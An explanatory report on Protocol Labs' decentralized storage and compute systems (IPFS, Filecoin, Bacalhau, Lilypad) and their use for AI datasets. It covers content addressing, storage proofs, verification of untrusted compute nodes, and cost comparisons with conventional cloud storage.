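# Protocol Labs and decentralized AI: compute over data, Bacalhau, and Filecoin for AI datasets

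## Protocol Labs, its data networks and the case for decentralized AI

Protocol Labs is a computing company that Juan Benet founded in 2014. It is best known for two systems that let people store and share files without depending on any one company's servers. IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, is a set of open protocols that computers use to find, fetch and check files among themselves. Filecoin is a storage network built around a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Storage operators on the network earn money for keeping other people's data and must prove that they hold it. Both systems predate the present wave of AI, but since about 2022 their backers have also promoted them for storing AI models and the datasets used to train them. They argue that this would make AI more open, easier to trace and less dependent on a few large firms.

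Benet studied computer science at Stanford and finished a master's degree in 2012, according to Protocol Labs Research's *Juan Benet*. Protocol Labs' timeline dates the first ideas and prototypes for IPFS and Filecoin to 2013. Benet started the company to support IPFS, according to *Protocol Labs*, a profile by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the open internet. An early version of the IPFS software came out in 2015. Protocol Labs raised $205.8 million for Filecoin in 2017 by selling the network's digital tokens, and the network opened in 2020.

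The company also had a research arm with wider interests, including AI safety. In *Protocol Labs Research ∩ ACT*, a talk to mathematicians, Dalrymple (2022) described the firm as an unusual mix of "techno-optimism, tech-skepticism, & x-risk thinking", where x-risk means risk to humanity's survival. The topics on offer included better formal definitions of goal-directedness in AI systems. This work was separate from the proposal to keep AI data on Filecoin.

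### Naming a file by its contents

An ordinary web address identifies a file by its location, which is a path on a particular server. Whoever runs the server can replace the file without changing the address. If they take the file down, the link breaks, even if other people have copies.

Content addressing instead names the file by a hash of its bytes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, the hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

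The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a dataset file containing only the word "hello" into a 256-bit number that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. Capitalizing the first letter changes one byte of the file, but the new hash begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the old one. Changing a single label in a dataset with a billion rows has the same effect. IPFS software adds a short prefix to the hash that records which hash function it used and how it encoded the data. The prefix and hash together form the file's content identifier, or CID.

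Real datasets are too large to handle in one piece, so the software cuts a big file into blocks, usually of a megabyte or less, and hashes each one. It lists those hashes in a further block, hashes that block, and repeats this until one hash stands at the top of the tree. That top hash goes into the CID. A change anywhere in the file changes one block's hash, then the list that contains it, and so on up to the CID. Matching CIDs show that two files have the same bytes, but the CID also depends on how the software cut up the file, so two people who add identical files with different settings can get different CIDs.

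To fetch a file, a computer looks up the file's CID in a directory that the participating machines jointly maintain, finds which machines hold the blocks, and downloads them from one or more of those machines. It hashes each block on arrival and discards any whose hash doesn't match. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the sender, but does need to get the CID from someone trustworthy. People who don't run IPFS software can use a gateway, a web server that fetches files for them, but they have to trust that server unless they check the hashes themselves.

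Trautwein (2023), then an engineer at Protocol Labs, described two defining characteristics of IPFS in the talk *Design and Evaluation of IPFS*. It addresses content with CIDs, and it does not depend on a particular network transport to carry the data. Trautwein's slides also noted that IPFS is not a blockchain, which is easy to forget because of its association with Filecoin.

### Paying someone to keep the file

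A CID lets anyone recognize a file, but it remains valid even if nobody stores the file anymore. Each IPFS operator chooses which data to keep by "pinning" it, and the software may delete unpinned data to free up space. IPFS has no mechanism for paying people to store data, so a publisher who wants a dataset to stay available must run a machine that pins it, persuade others to do so, or hire a pinning service.

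Infura, which hosts blockchain infrastructure for software developers, stopped accepting new IPFS uploads on August 3, 2026 and scheduled its IPFS service to end on August 15. Filecoin's *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026) advised customers to move their data elsewhere before that date, keeping the CIDs intact. Data that only Infura held would otherwise be lost, and links through Infura's own gateways would break regardless. The post was also a sales pitch, since it urged customers to choose a host "that proves it still holds them", which Filecoin offers.

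Filecoin's designers built it to fill this gap. A client and a storage provider (the operator of the disks) agree on what the provider will store and for how long. The provider must then regularly produce cryptographic proofs that it still has the data. Providers earn fees from clients and rewards in Filecoin's own currency. The network's capacity grew quickly. Capacity is the disk space that providers have committed, whether or not it holds anything a client wanted to keep. According to Protocol Labs' timeline, it exceeded one exbibyte (about 1.15 million terabytes) within a month of the 2020 launch, and 12 exabytes across more than 3,300 providers in 2021.

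### Which organization is which

The name Protocol Labs now refers both to a company, Protocol Labs, Inc., and to a loose network of start-ups, funds, foundations and other groups. This is partly why it's easy to credit a claim about these systems to the wrong body. The company began turning its teams into independent organizations in 2021 and says it finished in 2024. Its website gives the network's membership as over 600 in one place and more than 750 in another. The site's timeline also includes milestones of firms other than Protocol Labs, Inc., such as the social network Bluesky passing 25 million users and Prime Intellect's 2025 release of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a run open to anyone with computing power.

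The Filecoin Foundation is separate from Protocol Labs. Its stated mission is to preserve important information, help run the open-source governance of the Filecoin network, and fund related research and development. Independent storage providers, rather than the Foundation, operate the disks. The Foundation makes much of the public argument for using Filecoin in AI.

The IPFS Foundation looks after the IPFS protocol. Its profile in the PL Network directory, *IPFS Foundation*, lists its work as standards, governance and community-building. The foundation grew out of a plan that Protocol Labs set out in 2023 in *Advancing IPFS and libp2p Governance*. The networking software libp2p carries traffic between IPFS machines, and several blockchains also use it. Under the plan, Protocol Labs would transfer copyrights, trademarks and websites to new foundations, and the engineers who maintained the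 software would leave to form their own organization.

That organization became Shipyard, but it did not fully separate from Protocol Labs. In *The end of IPFS at Shipyard*, Wood and Schmahmann (2026) announced in August that Protocol Labs would not renew Shipyard's funding and that Shipyard's IPFS work would end on September 30. Shipyard had been maintaining the main IPFS programs and running the public gateways ipfs.io and dweb.link. They wrote that Protocol Labs would decide what happened to the gateways next because it still owned the domains and the infrastructure.

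The remaining organization is Expanso, a company that separated from Protocol Labs in 2023. It maintains Bacalhau, open-source software for running computations where the data is already stored.

### Datasets, weights and where they sit today

A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other examples from which a model learns. Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Someone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data, and developers who publish "open weights" often keep the data private.

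Datasets and model weights can both be very large. Blythman, Arshath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Libraries, Integrations and Hubs for Decentralized AI using IPFS* that machine learning datasets are often hundreds of gigabytes. The big open datasets released since then are much larger. FineWeb, a collection of web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024 for training language models, took up about 44 terabytes. Downloading it over a steady gigabit-per-second connection would take about four days. Weights are smaller but still large. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly a terabyte at one byte each. Many useful datasets and models are small enough to fit on a laptop.

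Developers usually publish such files on an AI hub, a website where people share datasets, models and code. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. GitHub has long played a similar role for code but is poorly suited to very large files, and Kaggle, which Google owns, hosts datasets and data-science competitions. *Decentralized Technologies for AI Hubs* (Blythman, Arshath and colleagues, 2023) compared the popular hubs and found that they rely entirely on centralized cloud services such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The files may therefore be open to everyone while one company controls the website and another owns the servers it runs on.

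### The case for moving AI onto these networks

The 2022 and 2023 papers are early statements of the case for decentralized AI. Largely the same people wrote both, and they worked at Algovera, a small group building AI tools on blockchain technology, not at Protocol Labs. The 2022 paper acknowledges grants from the Filecoin Foundation and from the foundation behind Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data.

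Blythman and colleagues begin their argument for openness with resources that companies kept private, such as Google's image dataset JFT-300M and the weights of OpenAI's GPT-3. Even when a developer publishes files, the hub hosting them can later restrict or remove them, and the researchers noted that Hugging Face had come under pressure to do so with some models. On IPFS, as they described it, people can publish and fetch files without anyone's permission, and can download a file from several places that no single organization manages. They acknowledged that open release has dangers, and thought that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, could help someone discover new toxic molecules. But they also saw danger in leaving AI "in the hands of a few", with large companies as gatekeepers, and argued that openness lets more people study a model's safety and bias.

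The papers draw on two mechanisms for provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. One is the CID. Blythman and colleagues wrote that a user can use it to check that a model is the one a supplier promised, because any substitution would change the hash. The other is a blockchain marketplace such as Ocean Protocol, where the ledger records who published a dataset, who owns it and who may use it. The dataset is usually too big for the ledger, so it sits on a storage network.

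The complaint about concentration is partly economic. Both papers cite a 2022 estimate that three companies held about two thirds of the cloud market. Hubs passed their cloud costs on to users and made money from what users uploaded without sharing the revenue or ownership. Blythman and colleagues proposed spreading storage over many independent operators and putting hubs under decentralized autonomous organizations, groups whose members govern by voting under rules written into blockchain software. The 2022 paper concedes that most such organizations were only superficially decentralized, with a few members holding much of the voting power. Both papers predict that decentralized storage could "vastly reduce" what data scientists pay.

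Algovera also built some of this. It extended a Python library so that common data-science tools, including Hugging Face's, could write files to IPFS as well as read them. It also made a prototype hub called Metahub, with scripts that copied datasets from Hugging Face and another hub, ActiveLoop, uploaded them to IPFS and listed them on a marketplace. The listing mattered because, according to the 2022 paper, people have trouble discovering what is on IPFS, and a CID doesn't help those who don't already have it.

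The Filecoin Foundation made a similar case in *Leading AI Projects Choose Filecoin to Advance AI* (2024). It first warns that companies developing closed AI were hiding their data sources and training methods, and that power was concentrating in their hands. It then presents Filecoin as the open and transparent alternative, and as the "backbone" for AI among projects that pay independent operators to supply equipment such as disks and processors.

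The agreements that the Filecoin Foundation announced with this message varied a good deal in substance:

- SingularityNET, a developer of AI platforms, was to store metadata (descriptive records about its data and services) on Filecoin, and was exploring a working group on AI ethics.
- Theoriq had an AI agent ready for testing that answered questions about Filecoin from the network's own documentation. It was also considering one that would search a million documents in a collection of declassified CIA records already on Filecoin.
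- Nuklai, a data marketplace, had used Filecoin to make its metadata public.
- Bagel, a research lab, had the most ambitious plan: developers would train models as well as store them on the network, using the storage providers' own computing hardware.

Bagel's plan shares a premise with the Algovera papers, which extend the argument from storing data to computing on it. Blythman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that moving large datasets to distant processors is expensive, so the computation should ideally run where the data is. They took the term "compute over data" from the Bacalhau project, which Protocol Labs had started that year.

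## Running a job where the data is stored, with Bacalhau

Compute over data means sending a program to the machines that hold the data and bringing back only the output. A program is usually much smaller than the archive it reads, so this can avoid most of the network traffic. Bacalhau, software that does this, is named after the Portuguese word for cod, a pun on the initials of "compute over data".

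David Aronchick started the project at Protocol Labs. He had been an early product manager for Kubernetes, Google's system for running programs across the servers of a data center. In *The History of Expanso*, Aronchick wrote that the storage at Protocol Labs worked but the network did not. Users kept asking to have the data sent to their own machines for processing, but there was too much of it to send.

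He told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the project began in February 2022 and held its first Compute over Data summit that April. Some prototyping came earlier, since the code repository dates from November 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Bacalhau's team counted over 800 people, in person and online, at a second summit in November 2022. A beta release came out the same month, according to the year-end post *Bacalhau 2022* (fakela, 2022). A Compute over Data working group was to fund outside developers and agree on a common way of describing jobs, so that different projects' networks could run them.

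Bacalhau 1.0 came out in May 2023, when Expanso separated from Protocol Labs with Aronchick as its chief executive. In November 2023 Expanso raised $7.5 million in a seed round led by General Catalyst and Hetz Ventures. Aronchick told VentureBeat the team had realized early that the idea was "much larger than just Filecoin".

### One job, step by step

A Bacalhau network has compute nodes, which run jobs, and at least one orchestrator, which receives jobs and assigns them. One machine can do both, according to Bacalhau's *Key Concepts*.

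Suppose a conservation group has a petabyte of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras: 200 million images of 5 megabytes each, on 20 servers in different countries. Most show only grass moving in the wind, and the group wants to find the ones with animals. Following the sequence in Bacalhau's current documentation, the job would go like this:

1. A user packages an image-recognition model as a Docker container, a bundle that includes all the software a program needs. (A smaller program could use WebAssembly, a compact format that runs in a restricted environment.) The user then submits a short file that names the container, the input data and the destination for the results.
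2. The orchestrator chooses compute nodes based on where the photographs are, which nodes have spare capacity, and what the job requires, such as a graphics processor.
3. Each node downloads the container, attaches the photographs as an input folder, and runs the model in isolation from the rest of the machine.
4. When the model finishes, the node copies its output to storage that the user chose, such as a folder on Amazon's S3 service. The orchestrator then updates the job's status.

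If the container takes up 5 gigabytes, sending it to 20 servers uses 100 gigabytes of traffic. Returning a 100-byte line of results for each photograph adds 20 gigabytes. The total of 120 gigabytes is about one eight-thousandth of the petabyte that stays where it is. If every server has a graphics processor that handles 100 images a second, the job takes about 28 hours.

The servers need those processors, but machines built for cheap storage often have none. A node that doesn't have the data can still run the job by fetching its input over the network, but this saves little or nothing.

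In a 2024 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily, Aronchick said that by default the parts of a job do not communicate while running, and that users had to split up the work and combine the results themselves. Version 1.7 automated some of the splitting in 2025. According to Bacalhau's *V1.7.0 Release Notes*, the software can divide files on S3 by date or by patterns in their names, and it retries only the parts that fail.

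### When moving the program pays

The time needed to move a dataset is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so a petabyte takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. These times assume that the link runs at full speed without a break:

| Amount of data | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
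| 60 terabytes | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| 1 petabyte | 3 months | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 exabytes | 2,500 years | 250 years | 25 years |

VentureBeat reported that moving Protocol Labs' 10 exabytes over a "10GBps" network would take "billions of years", which is wrong by a factor of millions. It would take about 250 years at 10 gigabits per second, or 32 if "GBps" meant gigabytes. Even 250 years is somewhat artificial, because it assumes a single link. A thousand such links would move the data in about three months. Also, 10 exabytes is close to Filecoin's total capacity, not all of which held clients' data.

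The method works best when people need only a small part of a large amount of data. Aronchick gave Software Engineering Daily the example of video cameras that together produce petabytes a day. A machine near the cameras can run a model that detects cars or people falling, and send only the relevant clips. He also described a customer that had been spending $2 million a year to bring all its server logs into a central system, and saved money by first processing them on the machines that produced them.

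Sometimes data can't be moved for legal reasons, as when a hospital isn't allowed to send patient records elsewhere. In his history of Expanso, Aronchick proposes preparing data, and possibly training models, inside each hospital and sending out only the updates to the models' weights. Researchers have reconstructed private training examples from such updates, so his claim that this approach would never compromise patients' privacy is too strong.

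Compute over data does much less for training a large language model, because the training takes far longer than moving the data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At roughly four bytes each, that is about 60 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit link can deliver in about 13 hours. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use, and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about six weeks on 2,000 processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second.

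The processors also have to exchange updates constantly. An update to a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes and would take almost half an hour to send over the same link, so developers put the processors close together and connect them with very fast links. Some training methods exchange updates much less often, but they rely on specialized software, and Bacalhau's usual jobs don't communicate at all. Bacalhau is better suited to preparing training data or running a finished model over an archive.

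### Checking a stranger's result

An organization that runs Bacalhau on its own servers can trust the output about as much as it trusts the servers. On an open network, the compute node may belong to a stranger, who could save money by making up results instead of running the job. Bacalhau's first designers wanted an open network, so they needed a way to detect fake results.

The simplest way to check a result is to have several nodes run the same job and compare their outputs. This works for deterministic jobs, which always give identical output for the same input. In the older design that Bacalhau documented, each node hashed its results folder and encrypted the hash so that only the node managing the job could read it. The encryption prevented other nodes from copying the answer instead of running the job. The managing node then compared the hashes. Users could also make it wait for offers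 from many nodes and choose among them at random, so that a group of colluding nodes couldn't easily get every copy of a job.

Running a job three times takes three times the computation, and colluding nodes can still get a false result accepted. If one cheat controls three of a network's nine nodes, and a job goes to three nodes at random, the cheat controls at least two of the chosen nodes in 19 of the 84 possible sets. A false result therefore gets through 23% of the time if two matching answers are enough. Requiring all three to match reduces this to 1 in 84, but then one faulty node can make the job fail. Bacalhau's published code for version 1.0.3 let users set how many nodes had to agree.

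*Bacalhau research deliverables* (Marsden, dignifiedquire and Terrazas, 2022) proposed a cheaper scheme. Node owners would put down a deposit. Users would run most jobs on one node, but would run a random 3% on three nodes, without warning the nodes. A node that disagreed with the other two would lose money. The paper compared this to a train company that checks few tickets but charges a large fine. If a cheat gains *c* from each unchecked fake result and loses a deposit *D* for each checked one, cheating loses money on average when 0.03 × *D* is greater than 0.97 × *c*, so the deposit has to be more than about 32 times the gain.

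They estimated the extra computation at 3%, but their own numbers give 6%, because each checked job runs two extra times. The scheme also needed most nodes to be honest.

AI jobs often aren't deterministic. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. One node might give a wildlife photograph a score of 0.8713402 and another 0.8713401. Both scores are acceptable, but the result files would have completely different hashes. Rounding the scores to two decimals makes them match in most cases, though not when they are near a rounding boundary. In training, tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps.

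Marsden and colleagues had tried to recognize genuine runs from their patterns of processor and memory use. They left this method out of the first release because it needed much more work and would have been easier to exploit. Marsden still thought nondeterministic jobs were essential for Bacalhau to become widely used.

Secure hardware can avoid the need for the comparison. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The user then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defenses instead of the node's owner.

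The roadmap that Bacalhau's team published in November 2022 included most of these ideas. The team promised an early version of secure hardware on AMD processors by June 2023. The targets for September 2023 were verification of deterministic jobs by consensus, a reputation system for compute providers, and software that would let anyone become a provider.

The team shipped the hash comparison, but the architecture in Bacalhau's current documentation no longer has a verification component, and it includes neither secure hardware nor a reputation system. It has interchangeable parts for running programs, reading data and publishing results. For security, it isolates jobs, controls access to data and keeps logs.

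Aronchick told Software Engineering Daily that Bacalhau's logs record which container ran, on which inputs, and where the outputs went. They don't show what a program did inside its container, and someone who doubts the operator has little reason to trust the operator's log. He had hoped to give each job a single hash that would tie the program to its input and output datasets, which would help scientists reproduce each other's work, but in 2024 he said that Bacalhau was "not quite there yet".

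### From an open network to private ones

Early Bacalhau was closely tied to Protocol Labs' other software. Its nodes communicated through libp2p, and all of them heard about every new job and could bid for it. Results went by default to Estuary, a service that also stored them on Filecoin. The developers then removed these connections over several versions, as the release history from Bacalhau shows:

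- Version 1.2.1 dropped Estuary.
- Version 1.3, in 2024, made NATS, an open-source messaging system, the default way for nodes to communicate.
- Version 1.4, later that year, removed libp2p and the built-in IPFS node. Users can still connect an IPFS node that they run separately.
- Version 1.7, in 2025, introduced enterprise licenses.

The developers chose NATS to make networks easier to set up. Compute nodes now open the connection to an orchestrator, so only the orchestrator needs an address that other machines can reach. According to Bacalhau's guide to NATS, this helps on company premises and at remote sites, where firewalls often block incoming connections. The design also makes the network more dependent on whoever runs the orchestrators. Version 1.4 gave administrators a tool to approve, reject or delete compute nodes, according to Bacalhau's notes for that release. There is less need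 to check the nodes' results when an administrator has approved every machine.

Aronchick said that customers such as the US Navy and Lockheed Martin would never use a hosted service because they need software that can run without an outside connection. Expanso therefore kept the source code open but charged for the compiled programs it builds and supports. Under the version 1.7 terms, networks of up to five nodes are free and larger ones need a license. Above the limit, the software keeps working and only displays a notice.

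Aronchick also chose to keep sites working when the connections between them fail. As a result, Bacalhau schedules jobs more slowly than a system in one data center, and he recommended other software to people who need high throughput.

Expanso has since concentrated on business data. In June 2025 it announced a platform for processing logs and other data before companies pay to store and analyze them, and advertised savings of 40–80%. Bacalhau 1.8, released in July, added a connection to Splunk, a widely used log-analysis product, with a similar promise of savings. By January 2026 Expanso's product page listed connections to Splunk, Snowflake, Databricks and more than 200 other systems. The savings figures are Expanso's own, and the savings depend heavily on how much of its data a customer can do without.

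### How much people use it

The project's dashboard showed 20,000 jobs in November 2022. A year later, VentureBeat reported over 2 million jobs since the launch of a public demo earlier in 2023, and more than 50,000 monthly downloads of the command-line program. Aronchick said Expanso was working with the US Navy, Caltech, the University of Maryland, Prelinger Labs and WeatherXM, but declined to give exact figures for revenue growth.

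Two million jobs could be a great deal of computing or very little, since a job can be a one-line test or a week of image analysis. Some may have come from "canaries" rather than users. These are small automatic jobs that check whether a network is working, and Bacalhau's developers ran them until removing them in version 1.4, according to Bacalhau's list of changes. A canary that submits one job a minute would add about half a million a year. Aronchick did not break the total down. Download counts may also overstate use, because automated systems often download the same program each time they run. The named organizations are better evidence that someone found the software useful, though working with a company can mean anything from a trial to a large contract.

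In March 2026, Bacalhau's public code repository had 851 stars, which are roughly bookmarks by other developers, and 102 copies made for separate development. Kubernetes has more than 100,000 stars. The latest update to Bacalhau's code at that point was on March 6. The developers made 30 changes in the 90 days to mid-August 2025, but version 1.8 was still the newest release in June 2026, about 11 months after it came out. The open-source project is still active, but it is small and appears to be slowing. These figures don't measure Expanso's private sales, which could be growing.

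### Lilypad, a paid network for strangers

Lilypad is a separate project that kept the aim of an open market for computing. It began in September 2022 as a bridge that let a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, start a Bacalhau job and receive the result. This first version used Bacalhau's public network, which was free but, as Bacalhau's documentation warned, not guaranteed to be reliable. Lilypad launched its own test network in September 2023. The plan was for owners of idle processors to earn money by running other people's jobs, with Bacalhau managing the containers.

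Lilypad's announcements have mostly been about running AI models. A prompt to a language model is usually a few kilobytes of text, so it hardly matters where the data is. Lilypad's appeal is access to processors that would otherwise sit idle. In its introduction to the network, Lilypad acknowledged drawbacks, including delays and less control over the exact hardware than a system with a single owner offers.

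The full paid network, or mainnet, has been slow to arrive. In June 2024 the project opened a test network where participants earned credits that they could exchange for Lilypad's token once the mainnet launched. In a report that month, Lilypad (2024) expected the launch in the last quarter of the year. In December, Lilypad (2024) reported that the mainnet was still in development and its economic design was under review. A February 2026 listing on bots.so, a directory of AI computing services, showed Lilypad offering more than 27 open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama, but still sending every request through the test network. In June 2026 the PL Network directory still described Lilypad as a network that "will enable internet-scale data processing".

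## Storing an AI dataset on Filecoin and checking that it is still there

A program can run where a dataset is stored only if the dataset stays there. Someone who stores a dataset on Filecoin has to package the files, choose and pay for a type of storage, and keep checking that the providers still have the data and will hand it over. For example, a lab might want to publish 20 tebibytes (TiB) of training text, about 22 terabytes.

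### Packaging the files

The lab first runs the files through IPFS software to get a CID, which depends partly on how the software splits them into blocks. A 1-gibibyte file becomes 4,096 blocks of 256 kibibytes or 1,024 blocks of 1 mebibyte, and its CID is different in each case. A researcher who downloads the file, adds it to IPFS again and gets a different CID can't tell from that alone whether the file is corrupt or the settings were different.

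In early 2026 Shipyard, then the maintainer of the main IPFS programs, helped specify and build a fix called CID profiles. A profile is a shared set of rules for splitting files and arranging the hashes of the pieces. Programs that follow the same profile should get the same CID from the same files. Published CIDs don't change, so the lab should state which profile it used. It could also publish an ordinary SHA-256 hash of each file, which doesn't depend on how the file is packaged.

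Filecoin needs a second identifier, the PieceCID. Software bundles the blocks into larger pieces and computes a PieceCID for each one, as explained in *Proof of Data Possession (PDP)* by FilOz, the team that led the development of Filecoin's newer storage service. The PieceCID is the top of a tree of hashes whose leaves (the lowest level) are 32-byte slices of the piece. Users fetch the dataset by its ordinary CID, while Filecoin's storage proofs refer to the PieceCID. If the data is confidential, the lab has to encrypt it before computing either identifier.

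### Sealed archives and ready copies

Filecoin's original service is archival. Providers pack data into sectors of 32 or 64 gibibytes, according to Filecoin's *Mainnet*, a list of the network's settings, so 20 TiB fills at least 320 sectors. The provider then seals each sector by running a deliberately slow computation that produces an encoded copy unique to that provider. A proof of replication, posted to the blockchain, shows that the provider did this with the agreed data. Two providers who promise separate copies can't both rely on one stored copy, because their sealed copies are different.

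From then on the provider must keep proving that it has the sealed copy, which Filecoin calls proof of spacetime. Every group of sectors must pass a check each day in one of 48 half-hour windows. A provider that deleted the sealed copy would have to seal the data again in time for the check, which costs more than keeping the copy. A provider that misses a proof forfeits part of its collateral and loses some of its claim to future rewards, according to Filecoin's *Proof-of-Spacetime (PoSt)*.

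Sealing makes data slow to read, because reversing it can take hours per sector. A provider may also keep an unsealed copy, but the proofs don't require one. Slow reads are acceptable for a backup but awkward for a training set that people want to use every week.

Filecoin Onchain Cloud is the alternative for data in regular use. It keeps files in plain form, ready to send, and records proofs and payments on the blockchain. Filecoin opened it for testing on November 18, 2025, and planned a full launch for January (Filecoin, 2025). On March 26, 2026, Filecoin announced that it was live (Filecoin, 2026).

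The new service checks storage by proof of data possession (PDP), an idea older than Filecoin. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues showed how a client could test an untrusted server by asking about a random sample of blocks, without downloading the rest.

In Filecoin's version, a public source of random numbers determines which leaf of the data is checked. The provider must send that leaf to a contract on the blockchain, along with the hashes that link it to the PieceCID. For a 1-gibibyte piece there are 25 of these hashes, so the proof is about 830 bytes. The contract recomputes the top of the tree and accepts the proof if the result matches the PieceCID. Nobody knows in advance which leaf will be chosen, so the provider can't prepare the answer and delete the data.

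PDP has two weaknesses that matter to the lab. The copies are plain and identical, so a provider could delete its own and fetch the challenged bytes from the other provider. Filecoin's published settings for the service also give providers ten minutes to submit a proof, which is plenty of time to do this.

The other weakness is that a provider can pass every check and still refuse to release the data. FilOz lists availability among PDP's guarantees, but Protocol Labs' paper *Proof of Replication* notes that a provider may "submit valid PDP proofs yet hold D hostage and never release it", where D is the data.

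### What five challenges a day can catch

Each data set (here, a group of files that one client keeps with one provider) gets one proof a day. An earlier Filecoin announcement described hourly checks. Each proof answers five random challenges, regardless of the data set's size, according to *FWSS network capacity & gas forecast*, a tool for predicting the service's load on the blockchain.

If a fraction *f* of the data is missing, one challenge lands on data that is still there with probability 1 − *f*. All of *k* challenges do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of detecting the loss is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. At five challenges a day, that gives:

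| Share of data missing | Detected in 1 day | In 30 days | In 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 10% | 41% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 4.9% | 78% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 17% |

The daily proofs quickly detect when a provider drops a large part of the dataset, but they can miss damage to a few files for years. If a single 100-megabyte file disappears from the lab's 20 TiB, the proofs have less than a 1% chance of detecting the loss within a year.

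The lab can improve these odds cheaply by dividing the 20 TiB into 20 data sets. Each data set gets 5 challenges a day regardless of its size, so the total would rise from 5 to 100 a day. A 1% loss spread evenly over the data would then have a 63% chance of being detected on the first day. FilOz charges a flat $0.024 a month for proving each data set, so the change would cost an extra 46 cents a month per copy.

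Even five challenges are enough to make partial deletion unprofitable. Under Filecoin's specification for the service, the provider earns nothing for a day without a valid proof. A provider that deletes 1% of the data saves at most 1% of its storage costs and loses 4.9% of its fees on average. The expected loss exceeds the saving whenever the provider deletes only part of the data, provided the fees cover the costs and the provider can't get the missing bytes elsewhere.

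A provider that quits this service loses less than it would in the archival system, because it has put up no collateral. It loses its future fees and its place on the list of approved providers, and the client may lose a copy of the data.

### Uploading and monitoring

To pay, the lab deposits USDFC, a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar. It uploads the data once, to one provider, and a second provider copies it from the first. The software returns the PieceCIDs and the providers' identities. The lab can then follow each copy's record of proofs and faults on a public website.

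Somebody has to check that record. If the second provider fails during the upload, the software chooses a replacement, but at launch the service did not replace copies that failed later. Filecoin listed automatic repair and sealed backups as future work. Until repair is automatic, a client who sees repeated faults has to order a new copy while the other one is still intact.

The lab should also download part of its own data from each provider now and then and check the hashes. This tests whether the provider will release the data, which PDP can't test. By the same formula, if 1% of the files are missing or damaged, downloading 300 at random will turn up at least one bad file 95% of the time.

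### What 20 TiB costs

FilOz's *Storage Costs* lists a price of $2.50 per TiB per month for each copy. With the default two copies, the lab pays $100 a month for 20 TiB, plus a few cents for proving. It must also keep about $100 in reserve, enough for 30 days. If the account runs short, the provider may end the agreement and can remove the data 30 days later.

Downloads can cost more than storage. Filecoin Beam, an optional delivery service, charges up to $0.014 per gibibyte, or about half that when the file is already in its cache. The publisher pays this charge, not the person downloading, so one full download of the dataset would cost the publisher up to $287. Ten downloads in a month would cost up to $2,870, compared with $100 for storage. FilOz's price list has no charge for downloads directly from a provider.

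Filecoin's backers also sell storage through Fil One, a service they launched in June 2026 that works with software written for Amazon's S3. *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update* (Chan, 2026) gives its price as $4.99 per terabyte a month, with no download fees.

Large cloud companies usually charge for both. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, for example, has separate charges for storage, processing and network use. For Amazon S3's standard storage, ZeroDark.cloud, a cloud software project, listed $0.023 per gibibyte a month. Amazon's usual download rates have been around 9 cents per gigabyte, falling slightly with volume. These Amazon prices are a few years old, so the comparison is approximate:

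| Service | 20 TiB for a month | One full download |
|---|---|---|
| Filecoin Onchain Cloud, two copies | $100 | up to $287 through Beam |
| Fil One | $110 | free |
| Amazon S3 standard, older list prices | $471 | about $1,800 |

Filecoin is much cheaper on these figures, but the products aren't equivalent. Amazon keeps standard S3 data in at least three separate zones and repairs damaged copies itself. Some conventional companies are also cheaper than Amazon. In 2025 Backblaze charged about $6 per terabyte a month, or $132 a month for the lab's data. Hugging Face hosts many public datasets for free, so anyone publishing a dataset openly often has a free alternative to Filecoin.

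The $2.50 price may not last. Filecoin described it as a limited-time offer for early adopters. The owner of the service's contract can change the price by upgrading the contract, and the new rate applies to an existing data set the next time its client adds or removes files.

### How the providers perform

The service has a list of approved providers. A program named Dealbot uploads test files to providers, downloads them again and watches the proofs. At launch, a provider needed a success rate of at least 95% for storage and above 95% for retrieval, with faults in fewer than 1% of proofs. By November 2026, according to *Filecoin Onchain Cloud (FOC) Storage Performance* by the network measurement company ProbeLab, a provider needed 97% for both, each over at least 200 checks, with faults in no more than 0.2% of at least 500 proving periods. ProbeLab charted seven approved providers that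 month.

ProbeLab's *Filecoin Onchain Cloud (FOC) Storage Providers* lists individual results, including these four from November:

| Approved provider | Storage success | Proving faults | Retrieval success | Meets criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | 99.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | Yes |
| ProbeLab | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% | No |
| Mongo2Stor | 99.2% | 2.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Brown Storage UK | 96.9% | 0.6% | 99.8% | No |

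Retrieval worked well for all four. But three of them did not meet the criteria and were still on the approved list, although Filecoin had said at launch that a provider failing any threshold would be removed. ProbeLab's own provider passes on all three percentages, so it may have had too few checks to qualify. (ProbeLab therefore runs one of the providers that it reports on.)

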